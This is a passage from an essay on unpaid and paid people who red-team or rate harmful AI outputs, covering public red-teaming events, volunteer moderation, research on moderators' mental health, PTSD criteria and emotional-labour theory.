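The best-known event took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people exchanged 164,208 messages with language models in 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. Each participant had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. The models came from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.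 One of the 21 tasks was to get advice on stalking someone, so some participants presumably read text much like the letter about the neighbour's daughter.

If everyone took one turn, participants spent 1,870 hours in total, roughly one full-time employee's working year. Each person's exposure was small compared with the working weeks that Zhang and colleagues recorded among paid staff.

Participants benefited too. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, mention that SeedAI, one of the organisers, flew in 220 students from 18 states. The developers gained a large record of attacks on their own products. Staff from Cohere and Google helped write the later report, according to the summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, though its authors say they worked independently.

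Several later events dealt with milder material. In the autumn of 2024, 457 people enrolled in an online exercise with the US standards agency NIST, open to any adult living in the United States. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers chose a team for an in-person event from the thirty best scorers. One of them described the event as exhilarating in the blog post *Red Teaming 2* and was pleased to have met people from NIST and the White House.

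Singapore has held two events. In 2024, more than 350 participants in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). This task can hurt because people who know a culture well enough to spot its stereotypes may be the targets of some of them. The second event, in January 2026, tested whether applications leaked protected data. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes more than 80 invited experts from 14 countries, who had hands-on training, competed for three hours and could win token prizes. Their institutes nominated them, so many were probably still earning their usual salaries.

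Kennedy and colleagues argue that developers' own red teams are often too uniform and that members of the public notice harms those teams miss. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) adds that taking part can teach people how AI systems fail. On this view, the volunteers work for the public as much as for the developers.

### Users, voters and students

Most chatbots let users mark an answer as good or bad, and many let them report a harmful one. Users who report harmful answers come across them by chance. Someone who asks about a low mood and gets advice on self-harm has read it before they report it, so any distress comes from using the product, and the only unpaid work is the click. That click can create work for others, because some of the paid workers in Zhang and colleagues' study sorted through user feedback.

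Visitors to model-comparison sites do something close to a rater's job. On LMArena, for example, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, which is the same choice a paid rater makes for RLHF. But visitors choose their own prompts, so most won't see anything vile unless they ask for it.

Students and researchers who label harmful outputs for their own studies can't avoid the material so easily. A doctoral student who needs 2,000 labelled threats for a thesis may read every one. The student may have a stipend, but it would be the same for a thesis on a harmless topic. The student gets a degree or a publication in return, and if the student releases the labels, developers can use them free of charge.

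### What unpaid moderation is worth

Researchers know much more about volunteers who moderate online communities than about unpaid raters. These moderators are only a parallel to the raters, because they review users' posts rather than AI outputs. Platforms are relying more on volunteer moderators, since X and Facebook have moved from fact-checkers to community-based moderation, according to *The Gray Area* (2026).

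*Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) estimates what it would cost to replace Reddit's volunteer moderators with paid staff. The researchers used the private logs Reddit keeps of moderators' actions, such as deleting a comment or banning a user. Their data covered more than 800,000 actions by over 900 people in 126 communities.

The logs record when each action ended but not when it began, so the researchers estimated how long each action took from the gap since the previous one. If a moderator deleted one comment at 9:00:00 and another at 9:00:20, they counted the second as 20 seconds. If more than a minute passed, they assumed the moderator had stopped and started again, and gave the new action that person's median time for that type of action. They used public data, especially how often moderators post official comments, to extend the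 result to about 21,500 active moderators across the site.

Reddit's volunteer moderators worked an estimated total of at least 466 hours a day in 2020. At $20 an hour, the median rate for American moderators on the freelance site Upwork, that work would cost about $3.4 million a year (466 × 365 × $20), or 2.8% of Reddit's 2019 revenue. At the median Philippine rate of $6, it would cost about $1 million.

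The figure is a minimum because it leaves out private communities, messages to users, arguments among moderators about what to do, and time spent recovering. A moderator who reads a death threat, deletes it and takes five minutes to recover is counted as working for only a few seconds. Platforms that pay raters per task also leave out recovery time when they set the price.

The work is also very unevenly spread. The median moderator in the sample spent 10 seconds a day on logged actions, while the busiest tenth did 68% of the work. At the same $20 an hour, the DEF CON event would have cost about $37,000. If a million people each spent five seconds a day rating a chatbot's answers, they would put in nearly 1,400 hours a day, three times the Reddit estimate, without noticing that they had worked. A company can therefore gain a lot from unpaid screening that harms no one, and very little from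 the few volunteers whom screening does hurt.

### What moderation takes out of volunteers

For *Volunteer Moderators in Twitch Micro Communities*, Wohn (2019) interviewed 20 people who moderated the live chat beside video streams. None of them received money from the streamers, though some received small gifts such as mugs or event tickets. Some moderated for two or three hours a week, and one 18-year-old moderated for 60 to 70.

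Some of what they did resembled a flight attendant's job. Jasmine welcomed newcomers and talked more when the chat went quiet, because she thought an empty chat might make the streamer feel bad. Jared banned troublemakers himself so that the streamer, who had to be likeable to earn a living, didn't have to be "the bad guy".

The moderators complained more about ingratitude than about vile messages. Evan said of streamers, "You're getting paid for it. I don't even get a thank you." Emily had talked with her streamer about going to a convention together, then found that the others had planned the trip without her. Half of the moderators had seen viewers who were sad, angry or suicidal, and most had no formal training. Jared still wondered whether he could have found the right thing to say to one depressed man. Wohn found no one who described excessive secondary trauma, meaning distress caused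 by other people's suffering. But moderators of busy channels and of female or LGBTQ streamers found the abuse very stressful.

Dosono and Semaan (2019), in *Moderation Practices as Emotional Labor in Sustaining Online Communities*, studied 21 volunteers who moderated Reddit forums for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. All 21 had faced slights or prejudice against themselves or their communities. Six, most of them women, described burnout, and several of these had received misogynist abuse. One woman found it tiring to do the job for free but kept going because she wanted other South Asian women to have somewhere to talk.

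These volunteers were protecting people like themselves, so insults to the forum often applied to them too. A paid rater may have no connection with the group an output attacks, or may belong to it but gain no community from the work.

### Gift, emotion work or free labour?

Both studies call this emotional labour, but Hochschild's definition doesn't cover volunteer moderators because they have no wage. They do have an audience whose mood they try to affect, which paid raters lack. Volunteers at DEF CON have neither a wage nor an audience, so the definition doesn't cover them either.

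Hochschild likens emotion work to gifts between friends, which describes part of what happens on Twitch. Emily gave her time and expected friendship in return, and was hurt, as people are when a friend doesn't reciprocate. But Twitch also benefits from an orderly chat, and Emily had no such relationship with the company. The comparison fits even less well when someone reports a chatbot's advice on self-harm. The developer may send an automatic thank-you message, but it won't feel that it owes the user anything, and the user has no friendship to withdraw in response.

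The media theorist Tiziana Terranova offered a rival description in her essay *Free Labor* (2000). She used the term for unpaid online work that people do willingly and often enjoy, and that companies profit from, such as volunteers running chatrooms for the internet provider AOL. On her account, people can be exploited without being miserable or deceived, so the platform could be exploiting Frank even though he told Wohn how much fun it was to have a huge chat respond to his questions.

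Terranova's term describes unpaid screening better than either of Hochschild's does, because it covers work that people give freely and a company ends up with. It is less useful for judging welfare, because it applies equally to voting between two cake recipes and to spending an evening reading threats. Hochschild's questions about what people have to do with their feelings still help to distinguish these cases, even though her definitions cover neither case.

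Some volunteers would reject the word exploitation. In *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators*, J. Nathan Matias asked whether Reddit's moderators are exploited workers, citizens who look after public discussion, or oligarchs with little accountability. The published version, *The Civic Labor of Volunteer Moderators Online* (Matias, 2019), notes that their unpaid work also supports the platforms' business. More than one description can fit the same person. Chuck told Wohn that he wanted to help make a streamer's dream come true, and also that it was satisfying to ban an idiot after a bad day at work.

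### Paid and unpaid conditions compared

Unpaid people can stop more easily than paid raters. A DEF CON volunteer who disliked the stalking task could walk away and lose nothing, whereas a rater on a platform who did the same would lose pay and perhaps their place on the project. Volunteers can also protest together. In 2015, Reddit moderators closed thousands of communities to the public because they thought the company supported them badly. Many of the paid moderators who answered Pidoux and colleagues were afraid to speak up. Long-term volunteers are less free than they look, however. Several of Wohn's moderators felt that they had to be there whenever the streamer was live, and some Reddit communities removed moderators who had joined the protest without consulting members.

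Volunteers rarely have quotas, whereas one manager in Pidoux and colleagues' study had to hold his team to 50 tasks a day. Singapore's red teamers had only a live scoreboard, but it rewarded whoever solved a task first and may have hurried them just as much for three hours.

Neither group is clearly better trained. The Singapore volunteers had a practical session before they started, which is more than most of Wohn's moderators had. Paid raters usually have guidelines and qualification tests, but these teach them how to score accurately, not how to cope.

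Some paid workers get far more support than volunteers do. All 67 people in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional help such as therapy, and 72% had used it, although one interviewee said that well-being sessions weren't for vendors' staff. But most of the American data workers in the Alphabet Workers Union's survey had no mental health support from their employer. Wohn's volunteers mostly relied on each other. Barry and his fellow moderators vented to each other. He could do so freely, while a confidentiality agreement might make a paid rater hesitate.

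Volunteers tend to get more recognition than paid workers, though they want even more. Twitch moderators have a green badge with a sword, and a grand prize winner at DEF CON's 2024 challenge wrote about the win in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. By contrast, a paid worker interviewed by Zhang and colleagues recalled someone saying that the job sounded great because it meant looking at porn all day.

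Volunteers are worst off in legal protection. Paid workers can at least go to court over contracts and employment status. AOL's volunteers did sue, and Pidoux and colleagues report that the company settled for $15 million in 2011, after tens of thousands of people had run its chatrooms. Shared among 20,000 of them, that would be $750 each before legal fees. A volunteer with lasting symptoms may not even meet the usual American definition of post-traumatic stress disorder, which counts what people see on a screen only if it is work-related. Discord, Reddit, Twitch and Facebook also allow 13-year-olds to moderate, according to *It's Great Because It's Ran By Us* (2025), while a vendor could hardly hire a child of that age to review hate speech.

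None of these studies compares paid and unpaid raters directly, and comparing their results probably makes volunteering look safer than it is. Wohn interviewed people who were still moderating, so she would have missed anyone who had quit in distress. Of the 81 people who answered Pidoux and colleagues' questionnaire, 67 were unemployed at the time, and some of them may have felt freer to describe how bad the job had been. In a fair comparison, paid and unpaid people would rate the same outputs for the same number of hours, and researchers would track those who dropped out.

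## How much harm does the work do, and how good is the evidence?

Researchers have measured the mental health of content moderators far more often than that of raters. Moderators review users' posts, so these studies are only indirect evidence about people who score model outputs. They are still the best place to start, because they are larger than the studies of raters and one of them used clinical interviews.

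### The study with clinical interviews

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied two samples of moderators. Microsoft funded the research but had no role in its design or analysis. The researchers reached one sample, of 166 moderators, through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. These moderators spent about three hours a day on distressing material, and two-thirds had reviewed child abuse content. Most earned $30,000 a year or less.

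These moderators filled in standard questionnaires, on which a score above a cut-off suggests that a person probably has a disorder. About a quarter (25.9%) scored above the cut-off for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which a person has intrusive memories of a terrible event, avoids reminders of it and stays on edge. Almost half (48.5%) scored above the cut-off for depression. On average, they had 13 intrusive memories of their work in the previous two weeks. The paper also gives a PTSD rate of 47.8%, which is the same 43 people as a share of the 90 who reported a trauma serious enough for the diagnosis.

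The other sample was 45 people in the Seattle area, of whom 19 were moderators and 26 did technical support or labelled data that they didn't expect to be distressing. The two groups were similar in age, education, income and working hours. Trained interviewers, supervised by clinical psychologists, assessed everyone in person, then again three months later.

| Measure | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison workers (26) |
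|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | No interviews | 5.3% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | No interviews | 15.8% | 0% |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms, by questionnaire | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

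Five of the 19 US moderators screened positive for PTSD on a questionnaire, but interviewers found it in only one. If the questionnaire overstated the international rate to the same degree, about 5% of the international moderators had PTSD. Nineteen people are too few to support that correction, but the gap is a good reason to read the questionnaire figures as counts of people with many symptoms, not of people with PTSD. Gauthier and colleagues compare their questionnaire rates with a general-population range of 0.2% to 8.4% for PTSD. That range comes from diagnostic surveys, so the real difference between moderators and the general population is probably smaller than it looks.

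The study's largest effect is the difference in PTSD severity between the US groups, a Cohen's d of 1.50. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The moderators averaged 5.6 on a scale with a maximum of 80, and the comparison workers averaged 0.04.

However, the interviewers rated symptoms only in people who had experienced a trauma that fits the definition of PTSD. All 19 moderators qualified because of their work, but only one comparison worker did. The comparison group's average of 0.04 across 26 people would result if that worker scored one point and the other 25 scored zero because they had no qualifying trauma to discuss. The d of 1.50 therefore mostly reflects who was eligible for a score. The interviews show that moderators had some symptoms related to their work, but these were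 mild for most of them.

Gauthier and colleagues also report that moderators were 8.22 times as likely to have a current mood disorder. This rests on three cases among the moderators and none among the comparison workers. The ratio can't be calculated with zero cases in one group, so they must have counted a fraction of a case there. A single real case in that group would have cut the ratio to about four. The result for lifetime major depression is better supported, at 11 of 19 moderators against 7 of 26 comparison workers, but some of the moderators' episodes may have happened before they started moderating.

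On the questionnaires for PTSD and depression, the two US groups didn't differ reliably. The comparison workers also drank more. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these workers may have been a poor comparison group, because customer support staff are often highly distressed themselves. Three months later, the moderators still had higher PTSD ratings (d = 1.21), but the groups no longer differed in depression or mood disorders.

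Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show that moderating caused any of these problems. They didn't assess anyone before the job began, and they collected the data between June 2021 and August 2024, partly during the pandemic.

### What went with worse symptoms

Gauthier and colleagues also looked for what predicted worse symptoms. Negative automatic thoughts, such as "I'm a loser", were the strongest predictor. Their standardised coefficients for depression were above 0.7 in both samples, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in these thoughts went with an expected rise of more than 0.7 standard deviations in depression. More stress, more avoidant coping (pushing distress away), and feeling that the workplace gave wellness little priority also went with worse depression in both samples.

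Negative thoughts are a less useful predictor of depression than they appear from the numbers, because thinking "I'm a loser" is close to being a symptom of depression. Negative thoughts at the start also predicted depression three months later, but that analysis didn't account for how depressed people already were, and someone who was depressed throughout would produce the same result.

The number of hours a day that moderators spent on distressing content predicted neither PTSD nor depression, but Gauthier and colleagues warn against concluding that the material itself matters little. Most of the moderators they studied worked on such content for about four hours a day or less, perhaps because employers capped it, and the effect of exposure is hard to detect when nearly everyone has a similar amount.

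### Two surveys by the same group

Two surveys from Middlesex University in London cover a wider range of exposure. Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, surveyed moderators anonymously online. Later papers give different sample sizes because 213 moderators started the survey, 188 completed its measure of distress and 167 finished the whole survey.

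That measure, the CORE-10, asks ten questions about the previous week and gives a score from 0 to 40. Of the moderators, 34.6% had moderate to severe distress, and 53.0% scored above the cutoff that separates people who typically need clinical help from those who don't. Another 6.9% were in the healthy range. Pendse and colleagues cite the survey as finding moderate to severe distress in 93.1% of moderators, but that is the share outside the healthy range, and most of those people had low or mild distress.

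Anyone who saw the link to the earlier survey could answer, so distressed moderators may have been more likely to take part. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, addressed this by surveying a single company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. Of its roughly 200 moderators, 160 replied. They were younger than the earlier respondents, more often men and mostly based in Asia. Moderate to severe distress affected 24.4% of them, and the same share were in the healthy range. About a third (33.75%) reached the score associated with clinical depression.

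The rate might be lower because the first survey attracted unhappy people, or because this company treated its moderators better. It is still higher than the 17.2% that an earlier study found among students using the same questionnaire. Neither survey could reach people who had already quit, and the moderators in the first had been in the job for more than four years on average. Both surveys may therefore have missed some of the worst-affected people.

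In both surveys, moderators who saw distressing content every day were more distressed than those who saw it less than once a month. At the entertainment company, daily viewers scored about 4.5 points higher than weekly or monthly viewers, who scored almost the same as those who saw such content less often. Distress therefore seems to jump with daily exposure rather than rise steadily with frequency. This may explain why Gauthier and colleagues found no effect of hours, since nearly all the people they compared saw distressing content for some part of each day.

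In the 2024 survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work and feeling bad about taking breaks. Spence and colleagues conclude that a good working environment protects people. That is plausible, but they also suggest that difficulty disengaging from the work may be a symptom of distress. If so, adjusting for feeling bad about breaks could hide some of the harm the content does.

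At the entertainment company, more than half of the moderators (89) had previously answered players' queries in customer support, and half of these said that their wellbeing had improved since the move. Customer support is emotional labour by Hochschild's tests, whereas moderators at this company had no customers to placate, although three-quarters of them saw hate speech. Spence and DeMarco think the explanation may be the wellbeing service that the company had designed for moderators' problems. The moderators may also have misremembered how they felt in their old jobs. Still, some of them apparently found being polite to angry players all day worse than reading abuse.

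Both surveys questioned people only once. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators for 18 months, but they were using a psychological support programme, so the study can't show how the job affects people without one.

### People who work on model outputs

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on how red teaming affects people psychologically. There is slightly more now, though most of it concerns red teamers rather than raters.

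The average results from Zhang and colleagues' survey of 67 people were fairly mild. Respondents rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Those who worked longer without a break slept worse, with a correlation of 0.43. But only nine of the 67 were red teamers, and few can have spent all their time on model outputs. Zhang and colleagues also recruited through companies willing to pass on the invitation, and those probably weren't the worst employers.

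The interviews, seven of them with red teamers, describe a kind of harm that the averages don't capture. Zhang and colleagues call it moral injury, meaning distress at having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. One interviewee had to immerse themselves in white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk, then bring the language back to the team. People could feel worse about making a model produce harmful output the better they were at it. Another red teamer preferred to use a prepared list of prompts because they could then think, "I didn't come up with this."

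Other participants described effects on their lives outside work. One could no longer watch television programmes involving violence or crimes against children. Another felt both hardened and hypersensitive. These accounts are good evidence that such reactions occur, but they can't show how common they are.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* contains the only before-and-after measurements. Kim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, where many people regard such graduates as inferior to those of Seoul universities. Each participant had 45 minutes to make a chatbot produce demeaning text about people like them. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

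Participants' distress, which they rated from 0 to 100, rose sharply (d = 1.08), as did their negative emotions. They became more conscious of the stigma and thought less highly of their group (d = 0.47), but their personal self-esteem didn't change. Five of the 20 had reactions, such as a pounding heart, that were strong enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 of the 20 wished the session had been longer. One participant found the replies hurtful and was sad about her situation, but was also proud of completing the attack.

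The study had no control group, so some of the distress may have come from spending 45 minutes thinking about discrimination rather than from the chatbot. The researchers measured distress immediately afterwards, and nobody reported that it lasted. But the study may understate the harm to working raters, because the researchers turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma and gave participants a meditation break and a debriefing, which many raters don't get.

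An older survey had a more positive result. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic surveyed the well-being of the crowdworkers who attacked its models. According to Pendse and colleagues, the workers felt positive about the task. The models were much weaker then, so the result may not apply to present-day work. It is also compatible with the Korean findings, since people can enjoy an absorbing challenge and still be hurt by its content. If the Korean participants had been asked only whether they wanted to continue, their answers would have looked positive too.

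The most alarming accounts come from *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), for which the labour rights organisation Equidem interviewed 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. In IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, Equidem's staff describe workers who watched extremely violent videos and worked long hours without breaks, and say that some had mental breakdowns. According to a summary of the report, 42 of the 113 worked for Meta's subcontractors, so much of the evidence is probably about social media. The interviews can't show how common illness is, but they include people whom a survey distributed by technology companies would probably miss.

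### Does invented text count as trauma?

A rater who develops nightmares and can't stop thinking about an output may not qualify for a diagnosis of PTSD, however severe the symptoms are. Criterion A in the American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5, requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Epocrates' *DSM-5-TR Diagnostic Criteria for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2024) lists the four kinds of exposure that count in the current edition: experiencing the event, witnessing it, learning that it happened to a close relative or friend, and repeated or extreme exposure to disturbing details of such events (A4). For A4, the manual gives the example of police officers who repeatedly deal with details of child abuse.

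Criterion A4 for PTSD excludes exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures unless it is part of the person's work. A moderator who reviews many videos of murders may therefore qualify, but someone who sees one while scrolling at home doesn't. Clinicians have applied the diagnosis this way. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator with PTSD seen at a hospital in Barcelona.

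It doesn't matter much that raters mostly read, because Palo Alto University's guidance on diagnosing PTSD includes written accounts as a possible source of indirect exposure, such as the crime reports police officers review. The harder problem in applying this guidance to raters is that a chatbot can describe a murder that never happened, whereas a crime report describes a crime that someone believes took place.

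Read literally, A4 doesn't cover the murder the chatbot invented, because the disturbing details have to come from a real traumatic event. This restriction is sensible because if invented violence counted, the diagnosis would extend to horror film editors, actors and crime novelists, and it would be harder to distinguish trauma from unpleasant work.

But much of what raters read may be real. The passages that Sama's staff labelled for OpenAI came largely from the internet, and some probably described real abuse. People who review real ChatGPT conversations may read a user's account of an actual rape. A4 could apply in both cases. The letter about the neighbour's daughter is harder to classify. It threatens a real child if an angry neighbour requested it, but the child is invented if a red teamer wrote the prompt. The text is the same either way, and usually nobody tells the rater who requested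 it.

The manual's wording doesn't support using the rater's reasonable belief as the test, though one could argue for it because the belief causes the fear. A clinician deciding whether Sama's staff qualified could hardly check whether each passage described real events, so it would be more practical to ask whether a substantial part of the material did.

Whether model outputs can count as a qualifying trauma affects research as well as individual diagnoses. The interviewers in Gauthier and colleagues' study rated PTSD symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. If researchers used the same interview with raters and treated model outputs as fiction, they would record no symptoms for people who might be having nightmares every night. Even when the material is real, workers may not think of it as trauma. In the international sample, 109 moderators had reviewed child abuse content, but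 only 90 reported any qualifying trauma, so at least 19 evidently didn't count what they had seen.

A rater who doesn't meet Criterion A may still be unwell. A clinician can diagnose depression, or an adjustment disorder, which is a reaction to stress that doesn't have to involve death or violence. Researchers who want to know how much harm rating does should therefore measure symptoms without first requiring a qualifying trauma.

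### How much carries over to raters

*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) defines content review as work that requires a person to repeatedly view and classify potentially harmful material without being able to intervene. Rating harmful AI outputs fits this definition as well as content moderation does, though the two jobs differ in what people see, where it comes from and the conditions they work in.

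Moderators often review photographs and videos, whereas many raters only read. In the virtual-reality experiment that Pendse and colleagues describe, people reacted less strongly to a victim who communicated only by text, but they did react. Among the international moderators with a qualifying trauma, those who habitually thought in mental images had worse PTSD symptoms (a coefficient of 0.22), although the much smaller US sample showed no reliable effect. Text may therefore give less protection to people who picture what they read. The Korean red teamers became distressed by text alone.

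About 90% of the moderators and data labellers in Zhang and colleagues' survey worked with text. None of the studies separates people who only read harmful material from people who also watch it, so we can't tell how much less harmful text is. It seems reasonable to expect that text causes fewer intrusive mental images, but that hate speech in text affects members of the group it attacks almost as much.

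Knowing that a text is synthetic may help. Students in Koriat's study who watched a film of woodworking accidents calmed themselves by remembering that it was only a film, and a rater can do the same with a chatbot's story. But this fails when the output seems to reveal what real people think. One Korean participant felt that the chatbot spoke for "the whole world", because it had learned its opinions from society. Several others concluded that people probably held the same opinions privately. Synthetic images can also be hard to forget. Pendse and colleagues quote Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had red-teamed AI systems and expected to remember for too long "that dead face swinging from the hand fisted in its hair".

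Of the harms to red teamers, moral injury probably carries over least to raters. Much of the red teamers' guilt came from having provoked the output, whereas raters only judge it. Raters who read real conversations are an exception, because moral injury can also come from failing to prevent harm. Someone who reads a user's plan for suicide, scores the chatbot's reply and moves on to the next item may well wonder what happened to the user.

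Raters could fare better or worse than moderators, depending on their working conditions. A rater whose queue is mostly cake recipes and poor grammar should do better than a moderator who reviews reported videos. The entertainment company's results suggest some caution about this, though, because they group moderators by how often they saw distressing material, not by how much they saw. A rater who reads one terrible output every working day would count as a daily viewer.

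The US moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' study had advantages that many raters lack. Over half earned $90,000 a year or more, and 18 of the 19 worked in a team. Raters on platforms often work alone and don't see what their scores do in training, so they rarely have the supportive colleagues or the feedback that were associated with lower distress in Spence and colleagues' survey. Almost none of the American data workers in the Alphabet Workers Union's survey had a cap on their time with sensitive content.

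The moderators' rates are therefore a reasonable first guess for raters who read severe material every day. Perhaps a quarter to a third would have moderate or severe distress, and far fewer would have diagnosable PTSD. The rates are probably too high for people who see such material only occasionally. They may be too low for someone who reads it all day at home with no limit, because hardly any of the moderators Gauthier and colleagues studied worked that way.

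## What does suppressing distress do to the person who rates?

Moderators' symptoms could come from the material, from the effort of controlling their reactions, or from both, and the surveys can't separate these causes. Hochschild had a theory about the effort, and psychologists have since tested parts of it, mostly on people who serve customers.

### The feeling rules of rating

A rater is supposed to stay neutral, keep up the pace and not let revulsion distort a score. Few guidelines present this as a rule about feelings, and raters learn it from how others check their work.

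Many checks compare a rater's answers with other people's. For *Beyond the Explicit* (2026), a ten-person team labelled short videos, including some whose harm is only implied. They defined harmful content together, calibrated their standards and settled disputed videos by a majority vote of seven members. They reported a kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the share of items on which people agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two raters agree on 90% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8.

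Researchers, not a vendor, used these methods, and they also left out overly explicit videos. But a vendor that checks accuracy usually also treats the answer most trained people would give as the right one. This is reasonable, because a label that depends on who happened to read the item is of little use. It also means that a rater whose alarm nobody else shares gets corrected, and will probably discount that alarm next time.

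*Challenges and Considerations for the Creation of a Large Labelled Repository* (2021), a white paper on labelling disturbing online videos, goes further and suggests adjusting scores for each annotator's personal sensitivity. The simplest way would be to subtract each person's average from their scores. Suppose a sensitive rater averages 2.5, a calm one averages 1.5, and both give the letter about the neighbour's daughter a 3. The sensitive rater's score becomes +0.5 and the calm rater's +1.5, so the calm rater's 3 counts for more. This is fair if the sensitive rater marks everything up, but it removes useful information if that rater has been stalked and recognises the threat.

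Timers discourage emotion even when no one tells workers to suppress it. Content moderators often have about 10 to 30 seconds for a decision, and some make thousands of decisions a shift, according to Spence and DeMarco. Raters of model outputs usually get longer, but a rater who takes a minute to recover still falls behind.

Researchers can check annotators' accuracy without rushing them. For *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021), which involved labelling anti-Muslim messages, the researchers kept agreement up by showing annotators some of the errors from the previous batch. They also gave them ample time, advised them not to do the work in one sitting, and met them regularly to check on their mental health.

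Supervisors mostly enforce the rules through the same scores and completion times, since they seldom see how a rater feels.

### Three stances toward the job

On pages 187 to 189, Hochschild describes three stances workers take toward a job that makes demands on their feelings. Some identify with it wholeheartedly and risk burnout. Others separate themselves from it but blame themselves for doing so, and think they are "just an actor, not sincere". The rest also separate themselves and see nothing wrong with that, but may become cynical and come to dislike acting altogether. She thinks identifying with the job is potentially the most harmful, and that all three stances would do less harm if workers had more control over their working conditions.

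Hochschild was writing about people who perform for customers, so her stances need some adjustment to apply to raters. A flight attendant who identified with the job also identified with the airline. Few raters are likely to identify with their vendor, but a rater could easily identify with the work's purpose of keeping people safe.

Nadia, an invented rater, takes this view. When she reads the letter, she thinks of the girl walking home and feels she is the last person who can do anything. She checks the guideline again in the evening. When a reviewer changes one of her scores from 3 to 2, she takes it as a judgement on her character. Hochschild says workers like this are poor at "depersonalizing", or treating what happens at work as about the role instead of themselves. Hochschild thought women and younger or less experienced workers were more likely to confuse the two, and many data labellers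 are under 30.

Hochschild expected people like Nadia to burn out by going numb. One flight attendant described listening to a passenger: "All I heard was dead words." Numbness relieves stress by cutting off the feelings through which a person notices it, and it lets the person stay in the job. Over time, though, a person who gets used to faint feelings loses a way of understanding what is going on around them. After a year, Nadia might score the letter correctly without knowing that it had ever bothered her.

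Paul, also invented, uses the scale to score the same letter and thinks about lunch. He rarely dreams about work. One afternoon he notices that he has just rated a description of a child's death while eating a sandwich, and wonders what is wrong with him. Hochschild's flight attendants worried about being phony, but Paul isn't pretending to anyone, so he worries that he is callous.

Irene, the last of these invented raters, thinks of the scores as numbers for a machine and of the project as a way for the company to look responsible. She sleeps well and doesn't reproach herself. Her attitude resembles that of the *Quipper*, an unofficial newsletter for Pan Am flight attendants, whose editors wrote, "We deal in the illusion of good service," and warned that it was dangerous to take the job too seriously. Irene risks no longer caring whether an output is a 3 or a 4.

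Numbness differs from "going into robot", the flight attendants' retreat to surface acting when their workload rose. The attendants deliberately refused to put feeling into the job (p. 129), and some let passengers see that they were pretending. They could have ended the protest if the airline had hired more staff. A rater who is fed up with the quota could similarly choose to click through the queue and enter plausible scores, whereas a numb rater hasn't chosen to withdraw. A vendor that looks only at speed and agreement may not be able to distinguish the two raters.

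Hochschild's claim that identification is the most harmful stance rests on her interviews, and she didn't follow people from one stance to another.

### What the experiments and surveys found

In an experiment published in 1998, the psychologist James Gross showed 120 people a disgusting film. He asked some of them to think about it in a way that would stop them feeling anything, which psychologists call reappraisal. He asked others to behave so that an observer couldn't tell they were feeling anything, which is called suppression. The rest only watched. Both groups showed less reaction than the rest. Those who reappraised also felt less disgusted. Those who suppressed felt as disgusted as those who only watched, and their bodies showed more signs of arousal.

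In this research, suppression means hiding a reaction, not getting rid of it. A rater who works alone at home has no one to hide a reaction from while rating. Gross's experiment applies better to a rater in an open-plan office, or to one who hides distress at dinner by blaming a headache. The effort to stay fair while rating is closer to reappraisal ("it's only a chatbot"), which helped more than suppression in the experiment. But Gross tested reappraisal with a film, and a rater may have to do it eighty times a day.

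Service-work researchers have connected these experiments with Hochschild's ideas. Grandey (2000), in *Emotional regulation in the workplace*, recast emotional labour as a form of emotion regulation. *The impact of emotional labor on turnover intention* makes the usual pairing of surface acting with suppression, because the person hides a feeling that has already arisen, and deep acting with reappraisal, because the person changes the feeling before it fully develops.

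The most useful figures come from Hülsheger and Schewe's *On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (2011), a meta-analysis of 494 correlations from 95 studies. It covers surface acting, deep acting and emotion-rule dissonance, which is the gap between what people feel and what their job requires them to feel or show. Surface acting and dissonance had correlations of 0.39 to 0.48 with signs of poor well-being, so each accounts statistically for about 15% to 23% of the differences between people in those signs. Deep acting was only weakly linked to well-being. It correlated with better emotional performance (0.18) and customer satisfaction (0.37), which matter little to a rater.

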